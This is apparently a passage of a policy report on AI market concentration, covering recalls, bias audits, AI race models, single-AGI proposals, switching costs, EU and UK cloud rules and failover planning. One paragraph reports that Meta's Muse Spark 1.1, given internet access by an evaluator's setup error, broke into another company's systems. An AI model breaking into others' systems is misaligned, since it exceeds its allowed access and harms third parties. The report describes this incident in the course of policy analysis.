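Recall can be just as quick, since Fable was shut down within five hours. If twenty companies had sold models with the same weakness, the government would have had to identify the models and then issue twenty orders. The real situation may have been close to this, however, since Anthropic found that eight other models could produce the same exploit. Recalling one model does little good when its dangerous ability is common. Having few providers also doesn't make an open-weight model easier to recall, because users run their own copies.

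### Rare faults and bias

Suppose a model invents a drug allergy once in 10 million answers. A provider that gives 100 million answers a day produces ten such errors a day, and a few complaints may reveal the pattern. A provider that gives 100,000 answers a day produces one every 100 days, and its staff may treat each as an isolated mistake.

Smaller providers could get some of this benefit by pooling their incident records. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement to share safety information among its members, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that very few details of how the agreement works are public, so outsiders cannot judge how much it helps. Compulsory reports to a regulator would give a fuller record without requiring a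 concentrated market.

Concentration may also make bias easier to trace. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when employers use different algorithms, who gets a job depends on which firm hires first as well as on the rankings. Suppose Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them A, C, B. If Firm 1 hires first, it takes A, Firm 2 takes C and B gets no job. If Firm 2 hires first, C gets no job. An investigator who wants to know why B keeps missing out has to examine both rankings and the order of hiring, whereas with a shared algorithm there is only one ranking to examine.

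Auditing a shared system also takes less data. An auditor needs about 1,600 applicants from each group, or 3,200 in all, to detect reliably that an algorithm selects 45% of one group and 50% of another. Auditing fifty separate algorithms to the same standard would take 160,000 applicants. The large pymetrics study was possible because all the employers used the same vendor. But if each employer writes its own instructions for a shared language model, the bias may come from the instructions, and the auditor has to examine each employer separately.

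### Agreement among competitors

Six companies are few enough for their heads to meet in one room. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia met at the White House and signed the Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to make sure they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

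The accord was probably easy to sign partly because it is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalising industry self-regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive called it only "a start".

Competitors can also cooperate directly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Such tests can reveal problems that a company's own staff overlook. Felstead lists other possibilities, such as telling each other about near-misses, sharing computing power for safety tests and agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold.

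Antitrust law makes companies cautious about such agreements. Competitors normally may not agree to restrict output, as they would in a joint pause. Until 2024, American government guidelines on collaboration among competitors gave companies some idea of what was allowed. Felstead proposes new guidance and legal protection for genuine safety work. The legal concern is sound, because three companies that regularly discuss release dates could use the same meetings to fix prices.

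### How competition can reduce caution

A company that fears losing to a competitor may skip safety work to save time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models this mathematically. In the model, $n$ teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

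A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ measures enmity. At $e = 0$ a team does not mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has the same chance of winning, $1/n$. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$:

- Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of a rival is worth $se$, so the expected gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$.
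- If it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of $\varepsilon$. The expected loss is $\varepsilon/n$.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad \text{probability of disaster} = 1 - \frac{\mu}{en}$$

as long as $\mu < en$. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety. With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity reduces it to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

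Adding teams can raise or lower the danger. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 1$, the chance of disaster is 72% with five teams and 56% with two. At $\mu = 5$, where skill matters much more than risk-taking, it is 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two.

The model also assumes that the first team to finish takes the whole prize, that taking precautions always slows a team down, and that only the winner's precautions matter. It leaves out regulators, liability and customers who prefer a safe product. The winner-takes-all assumption fits today's market poorly, since leading AI models have been losing half their revenue share within months. It may fit better if one system eventually gives its owner a lasting lead.

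Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which arriving early improves a company's odds of winning but does not guarantee it. In the model, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the differences are more informative than the levels. Going from three companies to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points. Keeping all three but imposing a binding common limit on research speed lowers it by 69 points, to 6%.

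If Gan is roughly right, a government gains much more from a rule that binds everyone than from a merger. Such a rule would still be easier to negotiate and enforce with few companies. In the same model, a company that slows down alone reduces the risk only to 57%, because its rivals keep racing.

There is some experimental evidence that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants often chose the unsafe option, even when the private risk was highest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams are safer when they don't know how far their rivals have progressed, but the model does not include a public or an inspector who needs that information.

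### One project or several

Some people would go further and replace the competing companies with a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and their companies, and argues that it could be more secure, more legitimate and less open to misuse than projects run by large companies or one government. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman 2026) argues that a potential weapon of mass destruction cannot be left to oligarchs. Another argument is that every independent effort adds a chance of building a catastrophic system, and that many safe systems may be unable to undo the damage from one dangerous one.

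*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, weighs the effects of centralising Western AGI development. A single project would end the race among Western companies, but China might respond by speeding up. Pooling computing power could also give the West a larger lead and so more time to pause, although stopping might be politically hard for a project founded to beat China.

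Security could also improve or worsen. A single project would have fewer separate systems to defend and probably more government help. But it would be a more valuable target, and a large enough project could have as many staff and buildings to protect as several smaller ones.

The third effect is on power, which Forethought considers the strongest argument against centralising. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose misconduct, such as a model secretly built to serve one faction. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the public. Its founders could add checks and balances, but a later government could remove them more easily than it could remove a competitor. Forethought concludes that centralising is probably harmful overall, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

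The disagreement is partly about whether good rules can restrain a monopoly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI project could grow into a world government, a coalition of democracies should lead it under a temporary arrangement. *AI centralization and the one ring* deliberately covers only the dangers of centralised power, but concedes that high safety standards may be harder to maintain across many separate projects.

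For ordinary customers, a single project would be the most complete monoculture possible. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. That would keep prices down, but every product would still be built on the same base model.

### When a regulator depends on the companies

A regulator's strongest penalty is to close a company down. If the company serves a twentieth of users, other providers can probably absorb its customers. If it serves a third, closing it would disrupt hospitals and banks across the country, and the company knows this. The regulator may then accept promises that it would have rejected from a smaller firm.

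A regulator with only three companies to compare also has more trouble telling which precautions are affordable. If all three say that a test is impractical, there is no fourth company to prove them wrong. A small agency may have to borrow staff and computing power from the companies it inspects, and Anthropic offered to lend both after the Fable order. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the tiny American testing centre had no permanent leader in November, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House.

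Fewer companies can also mean that fewer people take part when officials write the rules. Nolan reports that only a handful of companies attended the August briefing on the voluntary American testing framework. Smaller developers worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models.

An evaluator that tests models for several large companies can repeat the same faulty setup for all of them. In a test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a setup error by the outside evaluator Irregular gave the model internet access, and the model broke into another company's systems. Irregular said the error was of the same type as one that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. The risk of repeated errors exists whether or not Irregular also ran Anthropic's test. A regulator can reduce it by requiring a second evaluator that uses different methods.

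Officials can also abuse a chokepoint. In the dispute over Anthropic's military contract, a court found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. When there are few suppliers, such a decision affects more customers, and favouring one company does more harm to the rest. Sastry and colleagues recommend legal and procedural safeguards for any control over computing power. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would help, but they could also slow an urgent recall.

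### France's standardised reactors

France's nuclear industry shows how a standard design can help a regulator and then cause problems at many plants at once. In 2021, one company, EDF, operated all 56 of the country's power reactors. According to the French nuclear regulator, then called ASN, they came in three sizes: 32 reactors of 900 megawatts, 20 of 1,300 megawatts and four of 1,450 megawatts.

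France's 900-megawatt reactors share most of their design, so the country's nuclear regulator, ASN, could review the common parts once and then check each reactor for local differences, instead of doing a separate full review for each. In February 2021, ASN set the conditions for all 32 to operate beyond 40 years.

That October, EDF told ASN about cracks in emergency cooling pipes at Civaux 1, one of the largest reactors. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under tension cracks in a corrosive environment. EDF found similar cracks at other plants, and by May 2022 it had 12 reactors shut down for inspection or repair because of the problem. Its nuclear output fell from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, although delayed maintenance also contributed.

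ASN identified 16 reactors as the most susceptible: all four of the largest and 12 of the 1,300-megawatt ones. The 900-megawatt reactors were much less vulnerable, mainly because their pipes were laid out differently. France therefore benefited from having more than one design even though it had only one operator. A single provider could similarly offer models that differ enough to fail separately, though two versions of one model may not differ enough.

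ASN warned in 2013 that the electricity system needed enough spare capacity to cope if a serious shared fault closed several reactors at once. Likewise, a regulator that encourages hospitals to rely on one well-inspected AI model should also make sure they can work without it.

The comparison has limits. Corrosion develops over years, and EDF could close reactors before a pipe broke. A faulty AI update can reach every customer in an afternoon, and an attacker may exploit it before anyone notices. AI providers can also release a fix much faster than EDF could replace pipes.

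### Weighing the trade-off

A small model shows when having fewer providers is safer. Suppose each provider has a 2% chance a year of releasing a dangerous model, independently of the others. The chance of at least one dangerous release is

$$1 - 0.98^3 \approx 5.9\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

with three or twenty providers. If providers have equal market shares, one failure reaches a third of users in the first case and a twentieth in the second.

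Which market is safer depends on how harm grows with the share of users affected. The table shows the expected yearly harm as a percentage of the harm that would occur if every provider failed.

| How harm grows | Three providers | Twenty providers |
|---|---|---|
| One dangerous release does all the harm | 5.9% | 33% |
| In proportion to the share of users affected | 2% | 2% |
| With the square of that share | 0.69% | 0.14% |

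The first row applies when a model gives one malicious user workable instructions for a biological weapon, because the harm hardly depends on how many other customers the provider has. In that case, three providers are more than five times as safe as twenty. The second row applies to errors that harm each person separately, such as wrongly refused benefits when the claimant has other income.

The third row fits failures that become worse when they coincide, such as outages that leave hospitals unable to take each other's patients. With a 2% failure rate and $n$ providers, the expected square of the affected share is

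$$0.02^2 + \frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{n}$$

so twenty providers are about five times as safe as three. Better oversight could reverse this result. Inspectors of the three providers would have to reduce each one's yearly risk from 2% to about 0.4%.

Shared mistakes also weaken the case for many providers. Suppose half of the 2% risk comes from a fault common to every model, such as an error in widely used training data. Expected harm in the third row then becomes about 1.3% with three providers and 1.1% with twenty, so seventeen extra companies add very little protection. They would add more if their models had fewer faults in common.

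A government might therefore want only a few closely inspected companies to train models with the most dangerous abilities, but many independent companies to supply models for everyday work in hospitals and banks. This would be difficult to arrange while the same general-purpose models have those abilities and do the everyday work.

The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer:

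- Market shares are unequal. If one of twenty providers serves half of all users, its failure does far more damage than the model assumes.
- The 2% risk may depend on the number of providers, through racing, better inspection or the budget each company has for safety.
- Some failures end within hours and others continue for months, and customers may or may not have a backup.
- Providers that share a cloud can fail together even if their models are sound.
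- Having few providers can raise prices, slow innovation and give companies or officials political power, none of which counts as harm in the table.

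## How far customers can switch models

A customer can often move a simple AI application to another model by changing a few lines of code. An application with fine-tuning, agents and security approvals takes much more work to move. Easier switching partly protects customers from a provider's failures, but it can also increase monoculture by helping them all move to the same model.

### What moves and what stays behind

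Suppose a hospital has an AI assistant that answers staff questions about treatment guidelines and books follow-up appointments. The table shows what happens to each part of the assistant if the hospital changes model provider.

| Part | How well it moves |
|---|---|
| Interface, the format of requests and answers | Easily, if both providers accept the same format |
| Prompts, the written instructions to the model | Usually well, but the hospital has to retest them |
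| Connections to tools such as the booking system | Easily, if they follow a common standard |
| Fine-tuned version of a closed model | Not at all; the hospital keeps its training examples and starts again |
| Stored embeddings | Only if the hospital keeps the model that made them |
| Agent memory | Well as plain text, badly in a provider's own format |
| Tests | Easily, and the hospital needs them to judge the new model |
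| Security approvals | Poorly; a new supplier usually needs its own review |
| Contract | Not at all; the hospital may owe money until it expires |

Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The assistant finds the right guideline by looking for the passage whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Numbers from different embedding models are not comparable, so if the hospital changes its embedding model, it has to recompute the embeddings of every passage. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per million tokens, doing this for ten million passages of 500 tokens each would cost only $500. The hospital may not have to do this, because it can replace the model that writes the answers and keep the one that computes the embeddings.

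Some systems also learn a string of numbers for each user to adapt the model to that person. *Don't Start Over* (2026) presents a way to convert these strings for a new model without going back to the user's data. Converting them from one model to the next several times in a row caused only a small loss. The tests used open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, and closed providers generally do not let customers insert such strings.

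Personal agents may be harder to leave. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) counts 29 Google products that feed or promote the company's assistant, including Gmail, Maps and Android. A user could perhaps export what the agent remembers, but a rival's agent might not get the same access to those products.

### How well prompts carry over

Several studies have given one model a prompt tuned for another. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), this lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average compared with the second model's ordinary prompt, and about 90% of its individual answers stayed the same. Two other studies found more benefit:

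- *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tuned prompts for DeepSeek-V3 on five reasoning tasks. The prompts usually helped GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 as well, though generally by less, and in a few cases they did worse than the untuned ones.
- In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, solved significantly more puzzles with prompts tuned for other models.

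A firm that has tuned its prompts carefully can lose more than these averages suggest, because it also gives up some of the gain from tuning. Very short prompts can carry over well too. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) removed everything from a prompt that one model did not need and gave the rest to five others. Prompts shortened for a small Google model worked 96.7% of the time on average, and those shortened for a Mistral model 88.8%. When a change of settings made even shorter prompts work on some models, those prompts worked on fewer of the others.

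Small losses in accuracy matter more for agents, which take many steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it completes a 20-step job $0.98^{20} \approx 67\%$ of the time. At 97% per step, it completes the job only 54% of the time.

### A company that had to move

In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), Casey, Roberts and colleagues describe how their employer, the software company Verint, replaced Claude 3 Haiku, which was about to be retired, in a service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint has to replace a model about once a year, and each replacement affects every product built on the old model.

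Eleven candidates passed Verint's checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. Two open-weight models from OpenAI then failed because they could not reliably produce the XML format the product needed. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, which engineers fixed by adding examples to the prompt. Verint dropped three more models because they were not clearly more accurate than the old one, and another because it was too slow.

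The company chose Qwen3-32B for most work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for processing files. Qwen's accuracy was an estimated 6 and 10 percentage points higher than the old model's on two test sets. The most accurate candidate, Claude 4.5 Haiku, was available in only one of four regions outside the United States, while Qwen was available in all four. The old prompt worked about as well as versions rewritten for the new model.

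This is encouraging, but Claude 3 Haiku was a 2024 model and easy to outperform. A firm switching between two of today's leading models could not count on the new model being enough of an improvement to make up for whatever the firm lost by switching.

Verint also had to correct its automatic grader, which was itself a language model. On the company's own questions, the grader accepted about 90.5% of right answers and 37.5% of wrong ones. If $c$ is the true share of right answers, then

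$$\text{share accepted} = 0.905\,c + 0.375\,(1-c) = 0.375 + 0.53\,c$$

If a new model's true accuracy is 10 points lower, the grader's score falls by only about 5 points, so a firm that trusted the raw score would miss almost half of the decline.

### When a move pays for itself

Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a month on a model, a rival is 20% cheaper and moving costs $300,000. The move pays for itself in

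$$\frac{300{,}000}{0.2 \times 100{,}000} = 15 \text{ months}$$

The firm could save less if the rival makes more mistakes. If the application handles a million requests a month and the rival gets an extra 0.5% of them wrong, that adds 5,000 mistakes. At $2 each to fix, they cost the firm $10,000 a month, which halves the saving and extends the payback period to 30 months.

If models last only about a year, as they do at Verint, the firm may have to move again before it recovers the cost of switching. But changing provider costs least when the current model is retired, because the firm has to test a replacement anyway. If moving to the same provider's next model would cost $200,000, choosing the rival adds only $100,000, which the firm recovers in five months.

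Much of the $300,000 would also pay for tests, adaptable software and a second security approval. The firm could use these in an outage even if it never switched models to get the lower price. A calculation based on price alone therefore undervalues the ability to switch.

### Common interfaces and routers

Many providers accept requests in a format that OpenAI made popular. For basic requests, a customer can switch models by changing the web address, access key and model name in their program. Special features still differ between providers.

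The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published as an open standard in November 2024, does something similar for tools. The owner of a booking system, for example, sets up a server that lists the available actions and the information each one needs. Any compatible AI application can then read the list and use the system. Connecting five applications to twenty tools could take $5 \times 20 = 100$ connections without a standard, but takes only 25 adapters with one, because each application and each tool needs just its own.

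Microsoft has an MCP server that lets AI applications use its Azure cloud, and Amazon's *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* describes one that lets them read the documentation for Amazon's cloud services. An assistant that uses Azure's tools can switch models but still depends on Azure. MCP also does not ensure that a new model will choose the right tool.

A router chooses a model for each request. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose combining routers with "judge" models that rate other models on qualities such as accuracy, legality and bias. A router might send simple arithmetic to a cheap model and a legal question to a specialist. It can choose a model before any of them answers, or collect several answers and pick the best, which costs more. Most of the researchers work for Martian, a company that sells routing.

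Routing could help small developers of specialist models, since they would not have to win over each customer separately. But the router becomes another shared supplier. If a thousand firms use a router that wrongly rates one model as the safest, they all receive that model's mistakes.

### How often customers switch

Customers switch models much more readily than they switch cloud providers. Leading model versions on OpenRouter typically lose half of their revenue share within twelve weeks, while fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider in a year. Using several clouds is more common than switching, especially among large customers, but Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that even these large customers generally spend most of their money with one provider.

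The a16z survey and Slash's payment data count companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic, but do not show how many could move a working application from one to the other. A company may use one provider for coding and another for customer service, with no backup for either.

### Switching rules in the European Union

From 12 January 2027, the EU Data Act bans switching charges, including egress fees, which are charges for transferring data out (Chizhik, 2026, *EU Data Act Makes Cloud Portability Mandatory*). The saving is small for many AI applications. At an illustrative 5 cents a gigabyte, moving 100 terabytes would cost $5,000, less than 2% of the $300,000 in the example above.

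Charges for using two clouds at once matter more to a customer that wants a permanent backup. The Act lets providers keep recovering the cost of transfers between the clouds. According to TechRound, Google has dropped its charges for these transfers, while Microsoft charges at cost.

Under the EU Data Act, providers can still impose penalties for ending a contract early, according to Particle.news' *EU Data Act Takes Effect, Forcing Easier Cloud Switching*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* says it is unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or only demand its data. The Act probably covers hosted models too, but providers can withhold their trade secrets, so a customer may not get the parameters of a fine-tuned model.

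In November 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting custom-made services with contracts from before 12 September 2025 from most of the switching rules, though not from the ban on charges, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal*. The exemption would not cover renting basic computing and storage. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) reports that the Council and Parliament were still working on their positions in June 2026.

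On 8 December 2026, the European Commission designated Amazon's cloud and Microsoft's Azure as the first cloud "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies. The Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites the difficulty of switching and the companies' large investments in AI among the reasons. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply.

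Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which now covers AWS and Azure, Amazon and Microsoft will have to make data easier to move and let users switch between software services offered through their clouds, as Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. A separate investigation into how well the law suits cloud services is still open. Amazon plans to appeal, and Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google, according to Faisal (2026) in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*. The gatekeeper designations cover clouds and not AI models, so they could make it easier to leave Azure without making it easier to replace GPT-6.

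### What Britain did about cloud switching

The CMA's 2025 investigation attributed low switching to egress fees and technical differences between clouds. It recommended considering Amazon and Microsoft for "strategic market status", a designation that would let the regulator set binding rules for their cloud businesses.

In March 2026 the CMA's board accepted voluntary steps instead. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), both companies agreed to waive egress fees for at least 180 days when a customer switches, to lower fees for using several clouds and to connect their data centres directly to competitors'. A long period helps firms that must test each application before moving it. The CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes* records Google's earlier argument that 60 days was enough for its own free-exit programme.

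*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October both companies had dropped the exit fees and begun connecting their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins and access across clouds. In November it began collecting evidence on access management and on Kubernetes, software that many firms use to run applications across groups of machines, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). The CMA plans another update in spring 2027.

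The CMA found no real progress on Microsoft's licensing, which makes some Microsoft software more expensive on competitors' clouds. It has proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, partly to examine whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

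A customer can keep a copy of an open-weight model, and no provider can switch that copy off. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap may be larger on unfamiliar tasks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a historical range of 6 to 18 months for the gap.

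A fallback model only has to be good enough for the job. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (Decentralization Research Center, 2026) makes a similar point, based on 36 interviews with people who build or study such alternatives. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) predicts that open models will take over more repetitive tasks, while closed developers may keep an edge where they can train on user feedback. A hospital could probably sort its mail with an open-weight model from last year, but a security firm looking for new software flaws might need the best model available.

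The largest open-weight models need a lot of memory:

$$\text{bytes} = \text{parameters} \times \frac{\text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). Even compressed to 4 bits per parameter, it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory before it handles any requests. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes, so the hospital would need two. At an illustrative $3 per chip per hour, keeping both ready would cost about $35,000 a month. Qwen3-32B, the model Verint chose, needs 32 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter and fits on one chip, which would cost about $2,200 a month.

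Renting an open-weight model from two hosts is cheaper because the customer pays the second host only for what it uses. Both run the same parameters, so the customer's prompts should work on either, though one host may compress the model more than the other.

Regulation could make it harder for customers to fall back on models they can download. A developer whose model crosses the European threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP has to reduce serious risks, which is difficult when anyone can download and modify the model, so it may decide not to publish the model. American export controls can also leave customers abroad without enough chips. A Malaysian hospital, for example, can download Kimi K3 freely but may struggle to find a local cloud with the hardware to run it. If a model were banned, customers would still have the copies they had downloaded, but hospitals and banks would probably obey the law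 and stop using them.

### When everyone switches to the same model

A backup can fail because it shares a cloud with the main model, lacks spare capacity or makes the same mistakes. Easy switching can also make customers more alike. Suppose five equally good models each have 20% of customers. One then improves, and moving to it would be worth $240,000 to each customer of the other four. If their switching costs are spread evenly between zero and $600,000, 40% of them move, and the improved model ends up with

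$$20\% + 0.4 \times 80\% = 52\%$$

of the market. If better tools halve everyone's switching costs, 80% of them move and its share reaches 84%.

If easy switching led more customers to the same model, a fault in that model would affect more of them, but they could also leave sooner. That trade-off is probably good for outages, which customers notice at once. It is worse for subtle errors, because customers do not leave a model they believe is working. Monoculture therefore falls most if customers keep different main models and switch mainly in emergencies, but few have a reason to choose a slightly worse model to reduce the risk to everyone else.

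### What a tested failover plan contains

Failover means moving work to a backup when the main system fails. For the hospital's assistant, a plan would include:

1. A list of tasks in order of urgency, with the longest time each can stop. Routine bookings might wait a day, but questions about drug doses might not wait ten minutes.
2. A backup model for each urgent task, on a different cloud, network and login service, with the contract and security approval already in place.
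3. Prompts and tool connections that work with the backup, and copies of the guidelines, training examples and agent memory outside the main provider's systems.
4. Test questions with answers that people have checked. Staff run them whenever either model changes. Small sets give rough results: with 51 of its own questions, Verint could say only that Qwen was probably 4 to 16 points more accurate than the old model.
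5. A rule for switching. Software can switch automatically after several failed requests, but a person usually has to decide when the answers are wrong, because wrong answers produce no error message.
6. Reserved capacity for urgent tasks, and a list of those that will wait.
7. A record of what each agent has already done, so that the backup does not book the same appointment twice.
8. A way to work without AI if both models fail, and a rule for when to return to the main one.

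The hospital also has to practise. Two independent services that are each down 1% of the time leave it with neither for only about 53 minutes a year, but only if the switch always works. If the switch fails one time in five, perhaps because an access key has expired, the figure is

$$0.01 \times (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.01) \approx 0.2\%$$

or about 18 hours a year. Sending 5% of ordinary requests to the backup every day would reveal an expired key or a broken prompt before an emergency. It would not show whether the backup can handle the full load, so the hospital also needs an occasional drill in which it moves all its urgent work.
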